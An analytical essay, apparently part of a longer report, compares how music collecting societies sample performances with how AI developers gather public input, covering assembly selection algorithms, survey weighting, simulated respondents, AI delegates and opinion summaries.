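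People also need to find their own view among the options. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday requests and found that their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad scales of values. The models leaned towards secular and individualist answers, and sets of four usually contained no answer that expressed traditional religious or family values. A religious participant could take part fully and still be unable to record what she wanted. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, so this problem is fairly easy to reduce.

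### Drawing lots among volunteers

Citizens' assemblies take more care than most AI projects over who gets in. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people and end up with a panel of 30 to 200. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that usually only 2 to 5% accept, and that graduates are among those more likely to do so, which means the volunteers are not a random sample of the people invited. If 20,000 people receive a letter and 3% accept, the organisers have 600 volunteers and know very little about the other 19,400.

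Organisers set quotas to correct the known differences. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with further quotas for age, education and region. The quotas make the panel resemble the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose that 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten, which must have five of each. Each graduate then has a 1 in 16 chance of a place, compared with 1 in 4 for each non-graduate.

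Some inequality is therefore unavoidable, but older selection software produced far more than necessary. It added people one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. In one real assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of no more than 0.03%. Those with the worst odds tended to belong to several over-represented groups at once.

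Flanigan and colleagues calculated that differences in how readily people volunteer can't even out their overall chances of selection. In a typical assembly, the volunteer least likely to be selected had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To make up for that, people like them would have to accept invitations more than a hundred times as often as the average person, which is impossible because the average person accepts 2 to 5% of the time.

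Their alternative, LEXIMIN, finds a set of panels that each meet every quota and assigns each panel a probability. It chooses the panels and probabilities to give the least likely volunteer the highest possible chance of a place, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using those probabilities. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. More than 40 assemblies had used the algorithm by mid-2021, and Zhang and colleagues also used it to balance their dataset.

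LEXIMIN draws from a short list of possible panels, so two particular volunteers may nearly always serve together, or never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes choosing with equal probability among *all* the panels that meet the quotas. An organiser could do this by drawing names from a hat and starting again whenever the panel missed a quota, but that would take far too long. The paper's faster method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its basic version gives volunteers less equal chances of selection than LEXIMIN does, but a second version can correct for this.

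The new method is better for groups that no organiser thought to protect. De Azevedo and Gölz hid one category of quota, such as age, from the algorithms and checked whether the panels met it anyway. Panels from their method did so more often than panels from LEXIMIN-type algorithms, which had no chance of meeting a fair number of the hidden quotas.

Selection algorithms can choose only from people who volunteer, so quotas share the weakness of weighting. Non-graduates who give up several weekends to discuss policy are probably unlike those who decline. Organisers can reduce this bias by paying for childcare, travel and lost wages, as Kyi and colleagues suggest. They can also set quotas for opinions, since an assembly on climate change could otherwise easily fill up with people who were already worried about it. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, chose its 108 members partly by their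 attitudes to climate change, according to *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies*.

Kyi and colleagues would give such panels a power much like that of a collecting society with an extended licence. Their proposed "consent assemblies" would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether a company may collect or reuse data. The assemblies could act for people it is impractical to ask, such as passers-by on a street with cameras, and for people who may be unable to give informed consent, such as young children. The proposal is a design exercise that nobody has yet tried.

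### What a test of representativeness would contain

A test for a public-input intermediary should start with a particular decision and the people it affects. The test in Article 12 is whether a society represents the owners of a certain type of work, not whether it is representative in general. Likewise, a panel of chatbot users might suit questions about tone but not questions about medical notes. Ziems and colleagues suggest finding a design's indirect stakeholders by asking who has little say in it, who is most likely to be harmed, now or later, and who might benefit in ways the designers didn't intend.

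The intermediary should then publish how many people it invited, how many agreed and how many finished, broken down by group. Totals alone would have hidden the trouble that older people had with Meta's software. The figures should include at least one characteristic that the intermediary did not use to balance its sample, along with people's opinions on the question itself. A short survey of a separate random sample could provide figures for comparison.

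An intermediary should also report results separately for groups whose interests might conflict. PRISM's all-white groups and the academic authors in the Google case show that an intermediary can do well on a simple measure while serving some people badly. If some people could not take part, the intermediary should state who spoke for them and who chose that person.

The opt-out is the hardest safeguard to copy. A songwriter can withdraw her songs from an extended licence, and a user can sometimes change a chatbot's settings, but someone who receives an AI-written leaflet can't opt out of the default that produced it. Since outsiders have less protection after the decision, the standard for representing them beforehand should be higher than it is for music.

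How representative an intermediary should have to be depends on what it claims. A developer can reasonably use a skewed panel as evidence if it discloses the skew and doesn't treat the result as a vote. An intermediary that claims to speak for the public should have to meet a threshold fixed in advance, and someone other than the intermediary or the developer should decide whether it has.

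## Counting by sample: whose use is recorded

A songwriter can join a collecting society, register all her songs and play them in bars every weekend for a year without appearing in any record of what those bars played. American societies record some kinds of music use almost completely and others not at all, mostly because of cost.

### From streaming services to bars

Streams are easy to count because streaming services already log every play. According to ASCAP's *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025), the society once employed people to listen to radio broadcasts and write down the songs on paper. Software now recognises recordings on thousands of stations by their audio "fingerprints". BMI (2025) continuously monitors a large percentage of the commercial stations it licenses and scales up the results to cover the rest. For television, societies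 match broadcast schedules with cue sheets, which tend to be less complete for live sport and local programmes.

For concerts, BMI identifies the 300 highest-earning tours and festivals each quarter and asks the headliners and opening acts for their set lists. ASCAP says only that its survey covers the higher-earning tours and festivals and some notable venues. The National Independent Talent Organization (NITO), a trade body, told the US Copyright Office that ASCAP directly tracks only the top 2,500 shows. That figure isn't comparable to BMI's 300, since one tour can include dozens of shows. ASCAP also follows the artists it finds through its survey, so if an opening act on a big tour later plays a small club, ASCAP will look for that set list too.

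Below the thresholds, performers can send in their own set lists. For most bars, shops, gyms and roller rinks, the societies use proxy data.

ASCAP takes a census wherever accurate data costs a low enough percentage of the licence fees from that medium. Commercial radio pays ASCAP many tens of millions of dollars a year and television pays hundreds of millions, so expensive monitoring is worthwhile. A bar's licence from BMI often costs roughly $400 a year. Paying somebody to note down the songs played there for one evening could use up several months of that fee.

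This argument is good but incomplete. Royalties fund the monitoring, and nobody gains if a society spends two dollars to send one dollar to the right person. But the rule also means that the quality of the record depends on how much the customer pays. A writer whose songs are mostly heard in places that pay low fees will be hard to find in the data, however many people hear them.

### Missing a song by chance

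Sampling can go wrong simply through bad luck. Suppose a society records a fraction *f* of all performances, chosen at random, and multiplies what it finds by 1/*f*. If a song has *n* performances, each one has a probability of 1 − *f* of escaping the sample, so the probability that the society misses the song completely is:

**(1 − f)ⁿ**

The number of performances in the sample follows a binomial distribution, with mean *fn* and variance *fn*(1 − *f*). Scaling up by 1/*f* gives an estimate whose mean is *n*, which is correct, and whose variance is *n*(1 − *f*)/*f*. Taking the square root and dividing by *n* gives the typical error as a fraction of the true figure:

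**relative error = √((1 − f)/(fn))**

With an illustrative sampling rate of 5%, the results are:

| Performances | Expected number in the sample | Chance of no payment | Relative error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 138% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 50 | almost zero | 14% |
| 10,000 | 500 | almost zero | 4% |

The writer with ten performances can't receive the right amount in any single quarter. She has a 60% chance of being credited with none, a 32% chance of 20 and a 7% chance of 40. On average she is credited with ten, so the method doesn't favour anybody, but she still gets nothing in most quarters.

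Sampling is fairly accurate for small writers as a group. If a thousand of them have ten performances each, the society's estimate of their combined total is usually within a few per cent. The estimate for a single song also improves over time. A song with ten performances every quarter for ten years has 400 altogether, and the relative error on the total falls to 22%. But most songs aren't performed for that long, and their writers have rent to pay every month.

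Real samples can be more likely to miss a song than the formula suggests, because it assumes that each performance is selected independently. If a society instead picks 5% of radio stations and one local station accounts for all ten plays, the chance of missing the song rises from 60% to 95%. This problem has shrunk on commercial radio as automatic monitoring has spread.

### Places that nobody samples

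Random sampling errors even out over enough performances, but errors caused by a gap in the sampling frame do not. If a society never samples small bars, it will miss a song that people play only in small bars, whether the song is performed ten times or ten thousand. Monitoring every radio station in the country would not change this.

The bars have still paid for their licences, so the society has to distribute that money. BMI's *Royalty Policy Manual* (2025) says it may distribute fees from unmonitored places according to performances in places where it has enough data. The effect depends on how similar the music is in the two kinds of place. Suppose the bars in a region pay $1 million, and local writers' songs make up 40% of the music in those bars but only 1% of the music on the radio. If the society uses radio as its proxy, the local writers get $10,000 instead of $400,000. These figures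 are invented, but an error of this kind would recur every year in the same direction.

In Germany, some royalties are divided using a proxy far removed from the use that earned them. GVL collects for performers and record producers, and its income includes fees for playing recordings in public. According to VUT (2026), a German music trade body, GVL distributes all of its income by broadcast airplay. GEMA, the German songwriters' society, stays closer to the original use for live events. It scales up from the set lists it receives and spreads the income from events without set lists over the events that have them (GEMA, 2023). Writers whose events sent in no list still lose money. Germany's Federal Court of Justice noted that under GEMA's collective method for 2010, a writer's payment was detached from what her own works had earned (BGH, 2015).

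Using set lists from some concerts to estimate what was played at others seems much safer than using radio play to estimate what bars play. But both methods work only if the places without records resemble those with them, and checking that would require the missing records.

### Do lesser-known writers lose money?

ASCAP, like the other societies that replied to the Copyright Office, denied that its methods hurt lesser-known writers, mainly because its system is, it said, "objective and agnostic". Within a medium, one performance of an unknown writer's song has the same basic value as one performance of a hit. ASCAP added that hundreds of thousands of its members had earned credits in 2024, and that streaming reports now capture a much wider range of writers than older methods did.

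The point about streaming is strong. A little-known songwriter with a few thousand listeners online now has her streams counted in a census, even if her share of the money is tiny. The other points are weaker. Equal value per recorded performance doesn't help a writer whose performances nobody recorded. ASCAP has more than a million members, but we can't tell from the number who earned credits how many of the others had performances that ASCAP missed.

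BMI argued that its combined data from radio, streaming, concerts and other sources closely approximate the mix of established and new songwriters in bars, nightclubs and gyms. This is plausible for recorded music, especially as BMI also receives data from digital jukeboxes and from the background music services that many chain restaurants use, but much less so for a bar where local musicians play their own songs. BMI also found it telling that businesses, not its own songwriters, were raising the issue. But that means little if, as Terry McDaniel suggested, such writers can't tell whether they have been paid correctly.

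On the other side, the Artist Rights Institute and two co-signatories argued that anything short of a census would inevitably miss local artists in local venues. The National Independent Venue Association (NIVA) argued that proxies favour the most commercially successful writers. Hypebot's *U.S. Performing Rights are broken and unreasonable, says NIVA* (2025) quotes its complaint that royalties from its members' fees often go to "entirely different writers". But CribNote Entertainment, also outside the societies, called proxies acceptable for bars and restaurants because logging the music every day would disadvantage both the businesses and the societies.

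NIVA's members would also like to pay less, as ASCAP pointed out, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make them wrong. Some of the best evidence for their side comes from the societies themselves. ASCAP says that writers whose songs are performed at unsurveyed concerts will still receive money if those songs appear in the proxy data from other media, but the songs of a band without radio play may not. It also says that live performers' songs vary so much that even a very well-designed sample of bars would probably miss an unacceptable number of performances. If so, data from outside the bars should miss even more.

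The critics can also cite BMI's manual, under which money from general licensing, which includes bars and shops, helps pay for bonuses on hit songs and the most-streamed works. Some of the bars' money therefore goes to popular songs because of a rule BMI chose, and better counting wouldn't change that.

Writers who mainly perform their own songs in small venues probably lose money from the use of proxies. The amount is unknown and may be small in dollars, because ASCAP says bars, restaurants and hotels with live music provide a very small percentage of its revenue. For a writer with no other royalties, it could still be most of what she is owed.

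### What would settle the argument

Congress's original letter, as quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office, complained that it was difficult to assess how efficiently the societies distribute this money from publicly available data. An audit could be fairly simple:

1. Draw a random sample of 1,000 evenings at licensed bars and small venues across the country.
2. Send someone to each one to record the music, then identify the songs and their writers.
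3. Calculate who would have received the licence fees if the societies had paid for those performances.
4. Compare the result with the actual payments, grouping writers by how much they normally earn and listing those who belong to no society separately.

ASCAP's objection to sampling bars doesn't apply to estimating what share of the music came from lesser-known writers as a group. A sample of 1,000 evenings would estimate that share quite well, even though it would miss most songwriters and so be useless for deciding how much to pay each one. If every evening counted equally, the margin of error on the average share would be at most about three percentage points. At $300 an evening, the fieldwork would cost $300,000, less than 0.02% of ASCAP's 2024 revenue. The societies already know whom they paid, so they would only have to publish those payments by income group.

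Step 2 is hard because recognition software works by matching recordings. It is less reliable in a noisy room and may not identify a local band's unreleased song, so the auditors would sometimes have to ask the band.

### Set lists from the performers themselves

The societies try to fill the gap with self-reporting portals. Songwriters enter the date, the venue and the songs they performed, and the society pays them from that record. Skates (2011), in *BMI Live Offers Royalties For Any Size Show*, reported the launch of BMI's version, which accepted reports of shows anywhere from a coffee shop to a football stadium for up to six months afterward. ASCAP's equivalent is OnStage. SESAC gives songwriters a year to report a show and receives over 17,000 set lists annually.

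A portal can solve both problems for a songwriter who performs her own material. The bar where she plays enters the sampling frame when she reports it, and every performance she reports counts, so luck matters much less. ASCAP also uses its portal, OnStage, to pay other members whose songs she performs.

Portals for reporting set lists leave out some songwriters. Richard Paul, who had earned royalties by reporting his, said that ASCAP didn't forward his set lists to BMI, so his BMI co-writers got nothing from his report. Portals also don't cover recordings that a bar plays over its speakers, or writers who belong to no society. A songwriter who doesn't perform depends on whoever sings her song to report it.

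Members benefit most if they know the portal exists and have the time, or a manager, to keep it up to date. NITO said that artists had repeatedly called the process too cumbersome for the money. The payments can be very small because ASCAP bases them on the venue's licence fee, which may be only a few dollars a day. *NIVA Says "We're Not Gonna Take It"*, an article from the law firm AGG, cites NITO's claim that some artists paid over $15,000 in performance-rights fees on a tour and received as little as $26 for performing their own songs. Those are extreme cases chosen by an advocate, but they help explain why a busy musician might not bother with the portal.

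BMI says its portal has paid for nearly a million performances since it began, a date its filing gives as both 2011 and 2015. Counting from 2015, that is about 100,000 a year. If each performance is one song and a set has ten songs, the portal records roughly 10,000 gigs a year. ASCAP estimates that tens of thousands of American bars and restaurants put on live music. Even allowing for gigs without BMI songs, the portal must miss most gigs, just as a chatbot's feedback form misses most conversations.

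### Small groups in a survey of 1,000

Surveys about how AI should behave have the same problem with small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If half of those ten favour a particular default, the margin of error on that figure is about plus or minus 31 percentage points, so the developer learns almost nothing about the group. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, the sample has a 37% chance of including none of its members.

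Survey designers usually deal with this by oversampling. They divide the population into groups, or strata, recruit more people from a small group than its size would justify, then give each of those people less weight in the overall result. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and recommends similar methods. It recommends that developers define the population they want to represent, recruit by quota within each group, and record raters' backgrounds in order to reweight their answers afterwards.

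Unequal weights make the overall result less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple way to estimate the loss. If *w* is the weight of each person's answer, the effective sample size is:

**effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)**

The effective sample size of a weighted survey is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, assuming that opinions vary about as much in every group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and the developer recruits 300 of its members in a survey of 1,000. Each of the 300 gets a weight of 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, and everyone else gets 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,298, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,298, or about 771.

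| | Ordinary random sample | With oversampling |
|---|---:|---:|
| People from the small group | 50 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 700 |
| Effective sample size overall | 1,000 | 771 |
| Margin of error for the small group | ±14 points | ±6 points |
| Margin of error overall | ±3.1 points | ±3.5 points |

That is a very good trade, since the developer learns far more about the small group and loses less than half a point of precision overall. But it can't do this for every group, because a hundred groups of 300 would need 30,000 people. Someone has to choose which groups get the extra places, and a group that nobody thought of will get none.

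Reweighting loses much more precision when it corrects a sample that was skewed by accident. Suppose that people without a degree make up half the population but only 50 of the 1,000 respondents. Each of them needs a weight of 10, while each graduate gets 0.53, and the effective sample size falls to 190. The weighting also multiplies the effect of any self-selection among those 50 by ten.

Weighting cannot help people who had no chance of taking part. OpenAI's 2025 survey required participants to read English, so someone who reads only Bengali had a selection probability of zero, as did anyone living outside its 19 countries. A developer could give extra weight to English-speaking Bangladeshis, but they would then be a proxy for their neighbours, much as collecting societies use radio data to estimate what bars play. Kish's formula does not reflect this exclusion because it uses only the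 weights of people who answered, so an English-only survey can have an excellent effective sample size. Simulated respondents, which are programs that answer for people nobody asked, are another proxy with the same basic problem.

The economics are similar too. Translating a survey and finding participants costs more per person in a small language, and its speakers may bring the developer little revenue. A developer that followed ASCAP's rule for deciding when to count would often leave these speakers out, and each decision would look reasonable on its own.

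### A song leaves evidence, and an opinion may not

AI developers have one advantage over collecting societies. A society has to pay each songwriter separately, so it needs accurate figures for individuals, whereas a developer choosing a default mostly needs accurate figures for groups. Random sampling error therefore matters less in an AI survey, as long as the groups are large enough, but gaps in the sampling frame matter at least as much as they do for a society.

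The societies have a more basic advantage, which is that they count events. A recording can prove whether a band played a song on Friday night, so an audit of bars would work. There is no similar record of what someone values. Their answer to a survey may depend on how the question is worded, and they may never have considered the issue before being asked.

Two people who prefer different answers from a chatbot may both have reported their preferences accurately, whereas if two people log different songs for the same performance, at least one of them is wrong. Xu and colleagues cite research on two widely used preference datasets in which raters disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and in which pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. They accept that separating real differences of opinion from errors remains difficult in practice.

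A developer can still check how stable the answers are by asking the same people the same question a month later in different words. If their answers change, the developer's figures are less reliable than the margin of error suggests, although it won't know which answer to use.

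## Software that stands in for people who were not asked

A developer that can't afford to survey Bengali speakers could use a language model to guess what they would say, which researchers call silicon sampling. This costs very little and gives an answer for every group, including groups no survey has reached, but its obvious weakness is that the answers don't come from anyone in the group.

Language models also stand in for people in ways that need less guessing. A delegate model interviews someone, then argues or votes on her behalf in a discussion she doesn't attend. A summariser condenses what thousands of people wrote into a page or two.

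Each kind of software relies on guesswork at a different point, which affects how closely it resembles a collecting society's proxy data. A simulated respondent is based on evidence from other people in other settings, as when a society uses radio play to estimate what bars play. A delegate is based on evidence from the person it represents, which is more like using one of a band's own set lists to estimate what it played on the rest of its tour. A summariser starts with a complete record, as a society does with streaming, so any loss happens when that record is condensed.

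### Guessing from a description

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to expect models to misrepresent the people they stand in for. People rarely mention their own race or disability in the text that models learn from, so a passage about a blind person is often written by someone sighted. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's most common answer over the range of answers its members would give.

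To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people across 16 American demographic groups and asked open questions, for instance about immigration. They collected both people's own answers and their imitations of other groups. They then told four models to speak as members of each group and checked whether the models' answers were closer to members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

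The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When asked the same question 100 times, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions, and turning up its randomness made it incoherent before its answers ranged as widely as people's.

Those were 2023 models, and current ones are far more capable, but tests from 2026 still find large errors for particular groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith et al., 2026), tested "digital twins", which are models given profiles of survey-takers. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

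Part of this may come from the method. *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that drawing one answer per simulated person, as Pew did, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. If a model assigns an answer a 70% probability for everyone in a group, it may give that answer every time.

Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, reports in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that its first test, in 2025, came within four percentage points overall on common political questions. The average error for subgroups was 10 points, and it could reach 30 for the smallest ones. According to the firm's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimates of opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average. The overall error can therefore be small because larger subgroup errors cancel out.

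*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Measuring these errors once and correcting for them would not work, because models do not err in a consistent direction. A correction that suited one model would make another worse. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared simulated mental-health scores with American data in which the gap between White and Asian people was 0.755 points. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 understated the gap, at 0.403 and 0.708, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 overstated it, at 1.447 and 1.736.

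In the preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, with an estimated difference of −0.41. The real difference was small and in the opposite direction, at 0.11. The study suggests access to air conditioning as a possible reason, a local fact that a demographic label leaves out. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a model's entire demographic identity barely changed its answers, moving them by less than 2% of their error.

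A simulated group might contain the right share of religious people and the right share of people who support legal abortion, but no religious people who support it. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for such gaps using two American surveys of 100 questions each. They measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one, took the distance that 95% of people fell within, and divided it by the same figure for distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers people about as well as another human sample would.

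Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, where lower is better. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, without modelling individual people, beat all six, scoring 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. The program had the advantage of using the real totals. When the researchers corrected the models' totals to match, the models did better than the program but still worse than a statistical method that also reproduced how pairs of answers go together. Larger models and more reasoning helped, but not enough to beat that method.

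Simulated respondents can help with drafting. In the windows study, they mostly predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of the four group comparisons tested. A developer could reasonably use them to find a badly worded prompt before paying for a survey. Counting their answers as public input is harder to justify, because the groups for which a developer most wants a substitute have the fewest real answers to check the simulation against.

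### Delegates and the instructions they follow

Interviews give a model much better material. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that had read two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers with 85% accuracy, normalised by how consistently people repeat their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, the model gets about 68% right.

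A delegate has to argue with other delegates as well as predict an answer. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested how well this works. The study began with 1,000 discussions in which agents, each representing a simulated person, drafted rules for swarms of AI systems. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time, which made it hard to see which agents had influenced which.

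The researchers therefore gave them something to fight over. In groups of five, agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. A separate AI, the Policy Writer, redrafted the budget as they talked. The study measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted, *a*, with the group's final budget, *b*:

**similarity = 100 − ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|)**

The subtracted part is called the total variation distance. Suppose that, on privacy, someone wants 40% of the money to go to consent rules, 30% to limits on government surveillance, 20% to collecting less data and 10% to personal ownership of data. The group settles on 25%, 30%, 20% and 25%. The differences are 15, 0, 0 and 15, and half their sum is 15. The similarity is therefore 85, which means that 85% of the money goes where she wanted it.

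A high score doesn't prove influence, because someone with popular views will score well even if her agent never speaks. The researchers therefore assigned instructions at random. They kept 5,947 of the 6,000 discussions they started, excluding 53 because models refused to discuss biological research.

Agents had significantly more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less, or give figures for the budget they wanted. Exaggerating the figures also increased their influence, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Telling an agent to be more or less analytical made no difference. Among five models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

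A parallel run of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, gives an idea of the sizes:

| Change to an agent | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---:|
| Target of 100 words a message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Lowest cooperativeness setting instead of highest | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Exaggerating them | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

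These effects are large compared with what an agent achieves on average. In the Gemini run, people's preferred budgets had a similarity of 75 with their own group's result and 69 with the results of groups they weren't in, so having an agent in the group raised the similarity by about 6 points. If the effects add up, an agent told to be brief, agreeable and silent about numbers would gain its person about 1.5 points, while one told to write at length, concede little and state percentages would gain about 10. Two people with equally good interviews could therefore have very unequal influence because one of them knew what to tell her agent.

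The people in these experiments were simulated, so the results show how agents respond to instructions but not which instructions real people would give.

### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 746 Americans, recruited through Prolific with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each participant took part in three processes, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

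On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated taking part directly 7.6 on average, having a delegate 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated delegates and direct discussion about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI. The study's headline figure, from a questionnaire filled in after each process, is that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. In the 1-to-10 ratings, which compared the three directly, delegates closed only a little over half of the gap.

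When asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly, but they were guessing, because nobody in the study had talked with other humans. They mostly felt that their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained that an agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative liked delegation more. This is awkward for a designer, because the setting people enjoy also gives them extra influence.

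The participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that delegates would help diffuse stakeholders, because these participants had already signed up for paid studies, and those who used AI more were happier with every process.

Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for their users, provides some evidence from ordinary use. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *HABERMOLT* that an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins new discussions by itself when it judges its notes sufficient. By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions.

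Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity within a discussion was 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike. When an agent's notes don't cover a question, the agent seems to produce the opinion the model would have generated without them, so this approach has the same weakness as simulation.

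Users could correct their agents at any time, and each week the site emailed them an action to review. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content or may not have looked. A correction changes only what the agent does next, so older opinions containing the same mistake stay in the count unless the user finds each one. A user who ignores her agent is still counted as supporting things she may not believe, whereas performers who don't report their set lists lose only a few dollars.

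### Summaries of what everyone said

When people answer for themselves, a developer still has to read the answers. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well 18 models summarize such answers. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and asked another 4,500 people to rate AI summaries. They used those ratings to train a judge, a small model that scores from 0 to 1 how well a summary represents a given opinion.

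The researchers gathered 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also used software to pick out unusual opinions across all ten questions. Those opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 for random groups of the same size.

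A gap of 0.036 is modest but not trivial, given that the best and worst models differed by at most about 0.1 in how well they represented people. The gap was similar for every model, so switching models wouldn't remove it. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and the judge may be worse at recognising unusual views.

The two methods of finding minorities found largely different people, with less than 10% overlap. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly about common themes. The software found people with rare arguments, such as one linking tariffs to conversations about race, who didn't necessarily think of themselves as unusual. A developer that protected only self-declared minorities would miss most of the people the software found.

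In a test of two models, the order in which a model read the comments made no meaningful difference, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. This is better than the result for delegates, where speaking later helped. Summaries stopped improving at about 100 opinions, so collecting more comments had limited benefits.

A summary of what most people want should give less space to rare views, but doing so is a serious fault in a search for overlooked problems.

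An alternative is to publish a few of the participants' own statements, chosen by a rule that protects minorities. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several such rules. One is called justified representation. If 1,000 people take part and the report has room for five statements, this rule requires that in any group of at least 200 people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person approves of something in the final five. A stricter version also assigns each person to one of the chosen statements, with roughly equal numbers assigned to each, so that two popular statements can't be counted as representing everyone.

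This guarantees a place in the report to any minority that is large enough, which an AI summary doesn't do. But the threshold is the number of participants divided by the number of statements, so a group making up 1% of participants would need a report with 100 statements to be sure of a place. Some of the votes may also be guesses, because on Remesh, the platform that supplied the data for the comparison, people vote on only a few statements each and a model predicts their other votes.

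### Would delegates help people with small stakes?

The best argument for delegates is that diffuse groups stay quiet because participating takes effort, and delegates reduce that effort. Someone with a dollar at stake won't read a 40-page proposal, but she might answer questions for ten minutes and let an agent deal with the next 20 proposals. Delegates could also discuss confidential or technical material that a developer can't present to the public. And if everyone has one agent, a lobbyist can't gain influence just by showing up more often.

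Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should make deliberation easier in a different way, by translating, summarising and helping people express themselves while leaving the deliberating to them. Public meetings favour people with time and confidence over shift workers and non-native speakers, and these tools would help reduce that imbalance. They also think that much of the value of deliberation lies in people changing their minds, which people can't do if they don't take part.

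The DeepMind study gives this last point only mild support. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after taking part directly and 13.9 points after using a delegate. Some of that movement could be ordinary inconsistency, because the study had no control group that answered twice without either process in between.

Unequal skill is a more serious objection. An organised group can test instructions and send the ones that work to all its members, as ASCAP sent its members a letter to sign. Thousands of agents would then have the same advantages, and because each had interviewed a different person, they would look less like a campaign than 4,600 identical letters did. People outside the group would mostly keep the default settings. Some people could also pay for a better model, although within the Gemini family the model mattered less than the instructions.

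A platform can remove much of this by giving everyone the same model, word limit and level of stubbornness, and by rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which nobody has tested. The platform could also ask every user for percentages, so that nobody gains from knowing to offer them. But it could then simply average the percentages, which would give each person equal weight and be much easier to check. Discussion among agents has to add something to justify the influence it gives to the better-instructed ones, and nobody has shown that it does for decisions about budgets.

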